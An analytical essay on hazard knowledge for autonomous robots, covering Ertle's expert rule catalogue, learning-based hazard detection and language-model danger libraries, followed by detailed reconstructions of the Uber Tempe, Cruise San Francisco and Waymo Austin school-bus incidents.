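A robot can use its memory of past tasks to avoid only things that have already gone wrong. A household robot should not have to experience a house fire before it can avoid causing one, so it needs some expert knowledge before its first task. In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) developed a way to supply that knowledge, then tested whether learning could fill the gaps that experts leave.

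His dissertation focuses on *object interaction hazards*, in which something the robot carries or puts down becomes dangerous because of what is nearby. For example, a robot clearing the table might put a plastic salad bowl on a ceramic hob because that is the nearest flat surface. If the hob is still hot, the bowl may give off toxic fumes or catch fire, even if the arm moves slowly, touches nobody and follows its planned path exactly. Similarly, watering a plant becomes dangerous if a power plug falls into the pot.

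### From a table of objects to a rule

Ertle's experts build the catalogue in four steps:

1. They draw up a table with a column for everything the robot may pick up and a row for everything it may encounter. Every pair starts out marked as hazardous, and the experts remove a mark only if they can find no hazard.
2. For each remaining pair, they describe the possible accident and rate its likelihood and consequences. Fire from a bowl on the hob gets 4 for likelihood and 1,000 for consequences. The product is 4,000, and anything above 1,000 is unacceptable.
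3. They look for the property behind the hazard. The bowl burns because it is plastic, so the rule covers any plastic object near any strong heat source.
4. They write a formula that multiplies the likelihood of the accident by its severity. The likelihood usually depends on the distance between the two objects.

While it operates, the robot predicts the situations its possible actions would lead to. A separate program applies the rules to each situation and adds up the risks. A planner then weighs the total against the length of the route and the value of the goal.

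The third step saves a lot of work, because a new plastic toy needs only the label "plastic" to come under the existing rules. But if somebody forgets the label, none of the rules about plastic will apply to the toy. Ertle deliberately kept the rules crude. He treats the hob as always hot, because a robot could misread the switch or the temperature, and he accepts the resulting false alarms.

### A formula that loses its digits

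To show how experts would set the numbers, Ertle uses made-up estimates from five of them. With the bowl touching a hot plate, they put the likelihood of a fire at between 5 and 15%, with an average of 10%. He takes the upper 99% confidence limit of the average, which is 18.4%. The corresponding limit is 4.3% at 5 cm and 1.0% at 10 cm. Since a fire could kill several people, he sets the severity to its maximum of 1, so the risk equals the likelihood. He then fits a curve to these limits and prints it, with d as the distance in centimetres:

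risk = −0.000003 d⁵ + 0.0001 d⁴ − 0.002 d³ + 0.0166 d² − 0.0748 d + 0.1836

At 10 cm, this formula gives a risk of −0.20 instead of about 0.01. Because the risk is negative, a planner that subtracts risk from a plan's score would raise the score for putting the bowl there.

The likely cause is rounding, as with Lorenz's printout. At 10 cm, the formula multiplies the coefficient of d⁴ by 10,000, so a rounding error of 0.00005 in that coefficient changes the risk by 0.5. Unlike Lorenz's error, which took time to grow, this one takes effect as soon as somebody copies the formula into a program. Ertle's own robot used simpler straight-line rules instead of the formula.

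### Seven fields from the hotplate

The robot was a small wheeled platform in an area divided into 15 by 10 fields. Boxes with printed markers represented a hotplate, a power plug and other objects, and an overhead camera read the markers. A person put the object the robot carried onto the platform. About once a second, the robot planned a new route, with a penalty of 0.1 per step plus the risk. It could not plan to enter a field with a total risk of 0.1 or more.

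For a flammable load at a distance of d fields from a hotplate, the rule was

risk = 0.7 × (1.1429 − 0.143 d)

At seven fields this gives 0.0993, so the robot is allowed to pass with a load of cleaning solvent. The 0.143 looks like a rounded 1/7. With exactly 1/7, the risk is just over 0.1 and the robot is not allowed to pass. Changing this number by one part in a thousand therefore closes the route, as would lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.099. The robot then takes a detour or, if there is none, stays where it is.

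A small change in the value of a goal can change a plan in the same way. In a simulated game with acid pools and a monster, Ertle's planner found a route to the exit at a cost of 22. A route that also collected a jewel cost 111, which is 89 more. The planner would therefore ignore a jewel worth 88 points but fetch one worth 90, even though the route to the jewel passes a point where two random moves would have about a 38% chance of being fatal.

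Ertle describes the robot's behaviour in a few scenes and gives no success rates. The robot drove straight to the goal when nothing was in the way, and it made a detour around a person. When it carried coffee and had to get past both a person and a power plug, it found no acceptable route until somebody moved the objects.

While carrying the solvent, the robot kept away from the hotplate but could pass close to a person. The object list described the solvent as toxic, but no rule connected toxic objects with people. A detour around the hotplate could therefore bring the solvent closer to somebody. In the last scene the robot carried a gun, which made every field too risky. It had no command for putting anything down, so it drove to the corner furthest from the person.

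### A cliff that grows after training

Ertle accepts that such a catalogue will hardly ever be complete. He argues that if two robots meet a hazard nobody foresaw, the one with a catalogue may behave more safely than the one without, just as safely, or more dangerously. Stored knowledge that does not fit the situation can even cause an accident. A robot that cannot learn will tend to repeat its mistake whenever the situation recurs.

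He therefore tested how reinforcement learning responds when a hazard changes after training. A simulated agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. It lost 1 point for each step and 500 for a fall, which ended the attempt. At first the shortest safe route took 4 steps. After 500 attempts the cliff grew without warning, and the shortest safe route became 22 steps. After another 1,500 attempts the cliff grew again, to 20 cells, which left a single gap and a route of 42 steps.

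The agent's experience was now out of date, and the route it had learned as best now led over the edge. The basic algorithms that Ertle used keep a separate value for each move from each field, so a fall from one field does not directly change the values for the field next to it. The agent may have to fall at several points to learn where the new edge is.

Ertle compared two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, each with five ways of deciding when to try something new. All ten combinations led to repeated falls before finding a safe route. With the best settings, most adapted fairly quickly, but with the worst, several still led to falls at the end. A self-tuning version needed no settings but adapted slowly after the second change.

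Many combinations still did much better than an agent that moved at random. Ertle concludes that people should deal with this problem before using such learning where a fall does real harm, but that it could help a robot whose rules have already failed. The robot would need a signal that something is wrong, and he suggests treating each press of the emergency button as a heavy penalty.

### Ironing and stacking

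People can also demonstrate a hazard without letting the accident happen. In Ertle's ironing task, a person wearing a head camera moved an iron over a board and pressed a key whenever the iron stood still on it. A program recorded the positions, angles and speeds of the iron and board and learned to predict the key presses. In the stacking task, the hazard was a narrow object standing upright on top of another, because it could fall off.

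Ertle trained three kinds of program on up to three demonstrations and tested them on a fourth. One was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that an engineer can read. The other two were small neural networks, a multilayer perceptron and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The table shows the share of risky moments each detected.

| Task and program | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 3 demonstrations |
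|---|---|---|---|
| Ironing: decision tree | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Ironing: perceptron | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Ironing: RBF network | 74% | 84% | 88% |
| Stacking: decision tree | 64% | 75% | 61% |
| Stacking: perceptron | 19% | 76% | 62% |
| Stacking: RBF network | 47% | 45% | 44% |

In the stacking task, the third demonstration made the decision tree miss about 15 more of the 106 risky moments. The perceptron also missed more, but it raised far fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy improved while the tree's got worse. Even after Ertle added the test recording to the training data, the tree found only 63% of the risky moments in that recording, so more examples alone would not have been enough. One reason may be that his settings kept the tree from making a rule for fewer than 62 recorded moments.

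Each task had only one test recording, and neighbouring moments in a recording are nearly identical, so these percentages depend on few separate events. Even so, a safety rule that misses 15 to 39% of the risky moments is too weak to use alone. Ertle recommends this kind of learning mainly as an aid during design, with experts checking the result. Readable rules help with that check. In the ironing tree, for example, Ertle recognised that a question about an angle was a meaningless leftover.

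### Asking a model what looks dangerous

Later researchers kept the idea of a robot that rates its own risks but tried to rely less on experts. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) states this aim for robots that work alongside people. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a newer source of hazard knowledge. In *Language as Cost* (2025), such a model identified possible hazards in a scene before they occurred, such as a person suddenly getting up from a chair or a closed door opening. A program then gave those areas a higher penalty on the robot's map, and a simulated four-legged robot planned its way around them.

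Such lists can be too long. In *Don't Fool Me Twice*, Ravie, Jong and colleagues (2026) found that a model questioned every four seconds produced 30 to 40 possible hazards in a 40-second run in which only one thing disturbed the robot. Fewer than 5% of its answers were correct. When the researchers asked only after a disturbance and described how the robot had drifted, four models gave correct answers 66 to 86% of the time.

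This comparison favours hindsight because a list of 30 hazards for a run with one cause cannot score above 3.3%, even though hazards that had no effect in that run may cause harm in a later one. The four models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best current ones.

### A library of mishaps

Ravie and colleagues use the answers to build what they call a danger library:

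1. **Detection:** The robot measures how far it strays from its planned path. If the deviation exceeds a limit set during an undisturbed run, a program saves the images and movements.
2. **Explanation:** A vision-language model receives an image with a description of the drift and names the likely cause, such as a fan.
3. **Measurement:** The program estimates how the disturbance weakens with distance from the fan.
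4. **Reuse:** When the robot recognises a similar object later, it plans a path that avoids the disturbance.

In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and windows, a drone with this library survived 81.8% of its flights. It survived 72.7% when it just kept 2.5 metres away from every object in the library, 59.1% with the better of two methods that listed hazards in advance, and 40.9% when it only avoided solid obstacles. The team reports 25 flights per method, but these percentages fit 22, which would mean 18, 16, 13 and 9 survivals. The difference between 18 and 13 could be due to chance.

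The team also tested a real wheeled robot whose cameras lost track of its position near textureless sheets. With the library, it spent an average of 3.7 seconds per run in this state, compared with 8.3 without it. These averages cover only successful runs, so they don't show how often the robot failed.

The method replaces some of the experts' work, but small differences can still matter. A gust that pushes the drone just past the limit adds an entry to the library and changes its later routes, while a slightly weaker gust leaves no record. The library also depends on a single answer from the model for each disturbance, so if the model identifies a harmless box as the cause, the drone will avoid boxes and keep flying past the fan. Ravie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method brittle in cluttered scenes and that the cause must be visible. The first mishap must also be mild enough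 to survive, so a robot should not learn about hot oil this way.

A mishap may also have nothing to do with the place where it happened. *Behaviorally Adaptive Multi-Robot Hazard Localization in Failure-Prone, Communication-Denied Environments* (2025) describes robots that explore without radio contact, so their base learns about hazards only from which robots come back. The method allows for breakdowns that hazards did not cause. Suppose, for illustration, that an area is as likely to be hazardous as safe, and that 80% of robots fail in a hazardous area and 10% in a safe one. One lost robot then raises the probability of a hazard from 50% to 89%. If 40% of robots fail in safe areas instead, the probability rises only to 67%. Underestimating the breakdown rate can therefore make a safe area appear hazardous.

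### Rules that a robot writes after an accident

A robot that writes its own readable rules may be the closest successor to Ertle's. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a language model write a robot's control programs and revise them after each attempt. When a two-armed robot on wheels turned on the spot, its rear hit a cabinet. From then on, the agent checked each movement of the base against the area the robot would sweep.

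In another case, an arm's elbow hit a camera. The agent then restricted the arm to ordinary postures and kept it away from the cameras. Later, the agent would not pick up a banana in front of the same camera because the forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera. It asked the operator to move the banana. These are single incidents, and the team did not measure how many accidents such rules prevent.

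One of the agent's programs also handled a change better than the agents on Ertle's cliff. The program had learned to find a cube under an upturned cup. The operator then changed the task by dropping the cube into an upright cup before turning the cup over. The program checked for a cup covering the cube, found none and stopped before moving the arm. The agent added the new case, tested it on old and new recordings, and completed the task.

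## The Tempe crash: assumptions written into a self-driving car

Rules written by experts can also fail on a public road. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

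The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her, but never labelled her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

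### From detection to impact

The car combined readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path. The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg and what path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
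|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
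| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The slight drop in speed had nothing to do with Herzberg. The car was slowing down for a right turn at the next junction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. This would have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. Three tenths of a second later, the plan was no longer possible.

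### Where the software expected people to go

Uber's engineers had tied each object's expected path to its label. The software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, as most drivers and cyclists do. It had no basis for predicting the path of an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

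According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final analysis, the software could recognise pedestrians away from a crosswalk but was not programmed to expect them to cross. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's measured movement, and only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the software could not recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks at all.

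Some evidence from North Mill Avenue supported this assumption. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north, and the stretch had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years. But Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. The company did not build this expert knowledge into its software.

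Under a third rule, whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. The NTSB gives no reason for this. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the software has confused two objects, and the old positions would then suggest the wrong direction.

Together, these rules kept the software from recognising that Herzberg was crossing the road. None of its expected paths led across the road, so her earlier positions were the only evidence of where she was going, and the software discarded them each time it relabelled her. Each change of label was a case of branching at a threshold, because the software then treated a moving person as a new, stationary object.

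Lost history explains only part of the error. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software could use her recent positions, yet it still predicted that she would move along the left lane. It apparently gave the assumption about bicycles more weight than a second's worth of evidence.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

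Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. That was a reasonable concern, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles had hit Uber's self-driving cars from behind 25 times, though the NTSB does not say whether any of these collisions followed a false alarm.

In Tempe, the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph during the suppression. At an average of about 41.9 mph, it travelled 61 feet (18.7 metres), which left it about 3.6 metres from the point of impact.

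To stop from a speed v within a distance d, a car needs a constant deceleration of

a = v² / (2d)

When the emergency began, the car had about 22 metres in which to stop, which required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². This was above Uber's limit, but just within the maximum of 9.0 m/s² that the police calculated for this car on this road. One second later, stopping would have required about 46 m/s², nearly five times the acceleration of gravity.

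The software then applied the same limits again. If braking within those limits could prevent the collision, it would brake as hard as they allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The delay made anything that stayed in the way harder to avoid, so the software could brake hard afterwards only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because a car ahead had sped up. If a real hazard stayed in the way, only the operator could brake hard.

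Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the collision. At the permitted rate of change, the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. By a rough calculation, braking within these limits from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that Herzberg would move along the left lane.

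### The brake that was switched off

The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake unit also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated what its brake would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with slightly different speeds and angles. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The brake would have acted 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency.

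These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian protection was meant to work. But an independent track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the results. In the test, a standard XC90 heading towards a moving dummy with a bicycle either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

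Each of Uber's design choices relied on something else to cover its weakness. A strong emergency brake would have made wrong predictions less dangerous, and an attentive operator would have done the same for a weak brake. Herzberg might have survived if the software had allowed for people crossing anywhere on a road, if Volvo's brake had been left on, or if the operator had been watching the road. We can't rerun that evening with only the label changed, so we can't tell whether a steadier label would have been enough.

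### The operator and the company

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, and the board thought that was probably enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

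The board also blamed *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch an automatic system less carefully when it rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or formal safety plan. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) quotes the company's reply that it did have safety policies and procedures. The board listed poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and too little protection against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision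 to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to the order of these causes. He argues that anyone would have lost vigilance after so many routine trips, so the board should not have singled out the operator. For preventing another crash, his point is strong, because Uber had made a person who was likely to stop paying attention the only safeguard that could brake hard in a real emergency. The board's ranking also isn't a verdict on guilt, since by law it does not assign blame. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, according to Ryan (2024), in *What's my role?*

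### The same crash with new software

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then, it had changed each of the rules involved:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It considered that a pedestrian might cross anywhere.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even when this could only soften an impact.
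- It could increase its braking four times as fast as before.
- Volvo's emergency brake stayed on.

Uber also put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

At the board's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

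The re-run is good evidence that the sensors had gathered enough information to save her, but weaker evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber ran the test itself on a case its engineers already knew. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the new version included other changes, so the re-run does not show which change made the difference.

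Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but that was at speeds of up to 25 mph, where a car travels about 11 metres in a second. At the 45 mph allowed in Tempe it travels 20 metres, so it has to react to objects further away, which are harder to identify. Uber's report therefore doesn't show whether the software could have worked without the delay at the speed Uber had introduced it for.

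### False alarms and late braking in newer systems

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), an analysis of how to govern self-driving cars, describes the Tempe crash as a failure to weigh speed against accuracy. That fits the one second in which the car suppressed braking, but the car did not need to label Herzberg accurately to avoid her, because a record of her earlier positions would have shown that something was crossing the road.

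Newer systems can still lose their record of an object. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulations in which the car ahead sometimes vanished from the sensor data for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking then began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision.

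The trade-off with false alarms also remains. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a learned driving policy and tested it in 150 simulated scenes. The average number of scenes in which the car was at fault for a collision fell from 34 to 11, but in the first set of runs, the number in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25.

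To reduce false alarms, the team had narrowed the strip of road that the brake monitors. In one set of runs, 12 at-fault collisions remained. Six of them involved obstacles about two metres to the side, which entered the strip too late or not at all. The brake also restarts its record of an object after a single missed detection, and then needs about half a second of new readings to estimate how fast the gap is closing. At the speed of the Tempe crash, the car travels ten metres in that time.

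A car can guard against false alarms without a fixed delay. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate monitor with its own lidar that checks the car's planned path for obstacles. When the monitor predicts a collision with a moving object, it brakes only after several scans in a row confirm the danger. But if something is already close and blocks enough of the path, it brakes at once, without first classifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. So far, Pan and colleagues have tested these braking decisions only in simulation.

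## One wrong label: the Cruise dragging and the Waymo school buses

In Tempe, changing labels helped to delay braking. In two later cases, a self-driving car correctly stopped, then moved again because of a single wrong classification. In San Francisco in 2023, the software classified a frontal collision as a side collision, and the car dragged a woman along the road. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a remote worker gave a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Each error led directly to the wrong rule, so both are cases of branching at a threshold.

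### Nine seconds in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed Market Street alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman had stepped into the crosswalk ahead of them against a red signal. She had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's lane when the Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

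Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis of the accident by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's timeline with details from a law firm's report for Cruise. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Seconds | Car's speed (mph) | Event |
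|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | Its front bumper hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

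The first stop lasted a twentieth of a second. While pulling over, the car reached 7.7 mph.

### How a frontal collision became a side collision

According to Exponent, Cruise's software dealt with a collision in four stages:

1. **Detection:** The software combined data from several sources and registered a collision when they exceeded a threshold, which varied with the situation.
2. **Type of object:** It sorted whatever the car had hit into two groups, large objects such as vehicles and "vulnerable road users". Anything it could not identify went into the second group.
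3. **Location:** It worked out whether the impact was at the front, at the rear or on one side, using the object's tracked position just before contact.
4. **Response:** It estimated the severity and chose a way of stopping. A severe collision called for an emergency stop. For a less severe one, the car would make an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road.

The second stage worked even though the software had stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian about 0.3 seconds before the impact, because the rule for unidentified objects still put her in the right group. Exponent therefore ruled out the lost label as a cause of the dragging.

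The error came in the third stage. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software tracked her in the wrong position and classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered the milder response, and the car pulled over.

Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its digital map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. Exponent calls the false detection of a side collision the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have prevented the dragging.

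The software also missed several later signs. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. At 3.8 seconds, her body resisted the car's movement enough to set off its traction control. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

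Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software worked as Cruise's engineers had designed it. Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape, since a car standing in traffic is a hazard. The rule to pull over was dangerous here because it depended on a position that the sensors could not measure reliably at such close range.

The choice between the two ways of stopping followed rules that engineers had written. The software that predicted how people and vehicles would move was a deep neural network that Cruise had trained on data. The published version leaves out the collision thresholds, the size of the position error and most of the description of how the car recognised objects, so outsiders cannot tell how small a shift in the woman's position would have produced an emergency stop instead. They also don't know how the wrong label got into the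 map.

### Three chances to do better

Before the collision, the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because its trained network predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to react when something unexpected happened.

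About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the car's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either of them would get in the car's own way.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in its lane exactly 0.78 seconds before contact, which left no time to detect her. Koopman's conclusion that the car could have stopped if it had responded immediately to her presence in its lane is therefore correct but of little practical use.

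The Cruise car had a better chance to react when the Nissan hit the pedestrian in full view of its cameras. Exponent argues that the second collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the first. This is convincing for a human driver, who typically needs two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another second to brake. It is harder to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car had 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment for braking. Koopman makes the broader and stronger point that a person who has just been hit in the next lane could end up anywhere nearby, so the car should have slowed down without waiting to predict where.

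The third chance came after the car had stopped. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not have driven on without checking. The car could also have waited for help. Remote workers in Arizona had a video and audio connection to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and could see and hear the bumps.

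Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any such collision. He suggests that Cruise may have had its cars pull over immediately because it had been publicly criticized for stranded cars that blocked traffic. This is his inference, and Exponent gives only the official purpose, which was to move the car away from moving traffic.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

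### A school bus and a one-word answer

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, also uses remote workers. On 12 January 2026, one of its cars did wait for a remote worker's answer, but the answer was wrong. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes the sequence of events.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, folding stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop then. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

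The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hit.

The worker's answer was wrong, and the car moved off after receiving it. It is reasonable to infer that the answer caused the car to move, but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also uncertain why the car sent the question. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing vehicles prompted the car to send it, but the preliminary report gives only the order of events.

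It also does not explain what the worker could see, how long the worker had to decide or what the software would have done without an answer. Nearly six weeks before the incident, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). In it, the agency asked what role remote workers played around school buses and what criteria they or the software used to decide that a car could proceed.

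### How far a car should trust an answer

A remote worker's reply is expert knowledge that arrives while the robot is operating. The car may act on it within seconds, and nobody can test it beforehand the way engineers can test a written rule in thousands of simulated scenes.

The question made an error harder to catch because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active. A worker would answer "No" after either missing the lights or mistaking the bus for another vehicle. With two separate questions, the software could have compared each answer with its own sensor data.

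A made-up example shows why that comparison matters. Suppose a car's sensors indicate an 80% probability that a school bus is loading. Suppose also that remote workers are right 98% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. If a worker answers "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.075

or about one in 13. A car that combines the answer with its own evidence should stay where it is, because waiting costs it perhaps half a minute and driving on could kill a child. A car that treats the answer as final drives past. The NTSB has not published which of these methods Waymo's software uses.

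The Austin incident also shows a limit to Koopman's advice to wait for remote assistance. Waiting would probably have helped in San Francisco, where the workers could see and hear that something was badly wrong, but the car in Austin would have done better to keep waiting without asking for help. Remote assistance is safest when a worker can tell a car to stay put at any time but cannot send it past a stop sign that its own cameras still detect.

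### An old feature and a new prediction

The car on East Oltorf Street was running software that Waymo had already tried to repair. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. That car had stopped beside a school bus, then driven around the front of it and past its stop arm as children were getting off. Waymo said that the lights and stop sign had not been visible from the car's angle, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

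Waymo's engineers were meanwhile investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing stopped school buses. They found a different cause, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Because of this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

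The old features had not caused this behaviour before, and better predictions would normally make a car safer, but the combination created a hazard. A test of either part alone could easily have missed it, because it arose only when the car was waiting for a school bus and a prediction was wrong about "waiting" versus "blocking".

Waymo did not disclose how the new predictions differed from the old ones, or which of these parts were neural networks and which were written rules. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman offers a possible explanation: a system trained as a single network from sensors to driving could struggle with rare situations that have their own rules, such as a stop sign mounted on a bus. Koopman makes clear that this may not be the cause. Waymo's account, which describes a separate prediction method and priority features, neither confirms nor excludes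 it.

The new software prioritised staying still for a school bus over keeping out of the way. Waymo installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the update. Waymo knew of no collisions from the fault but linked it to 12 traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

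The repair, as described, would not correct a wrong answer from a remote worker. The update also included unspecified improvements around school buses, but its main change addressed one cause of the violation, and the incident on 12 January had a different cause.

### Violations after the repair

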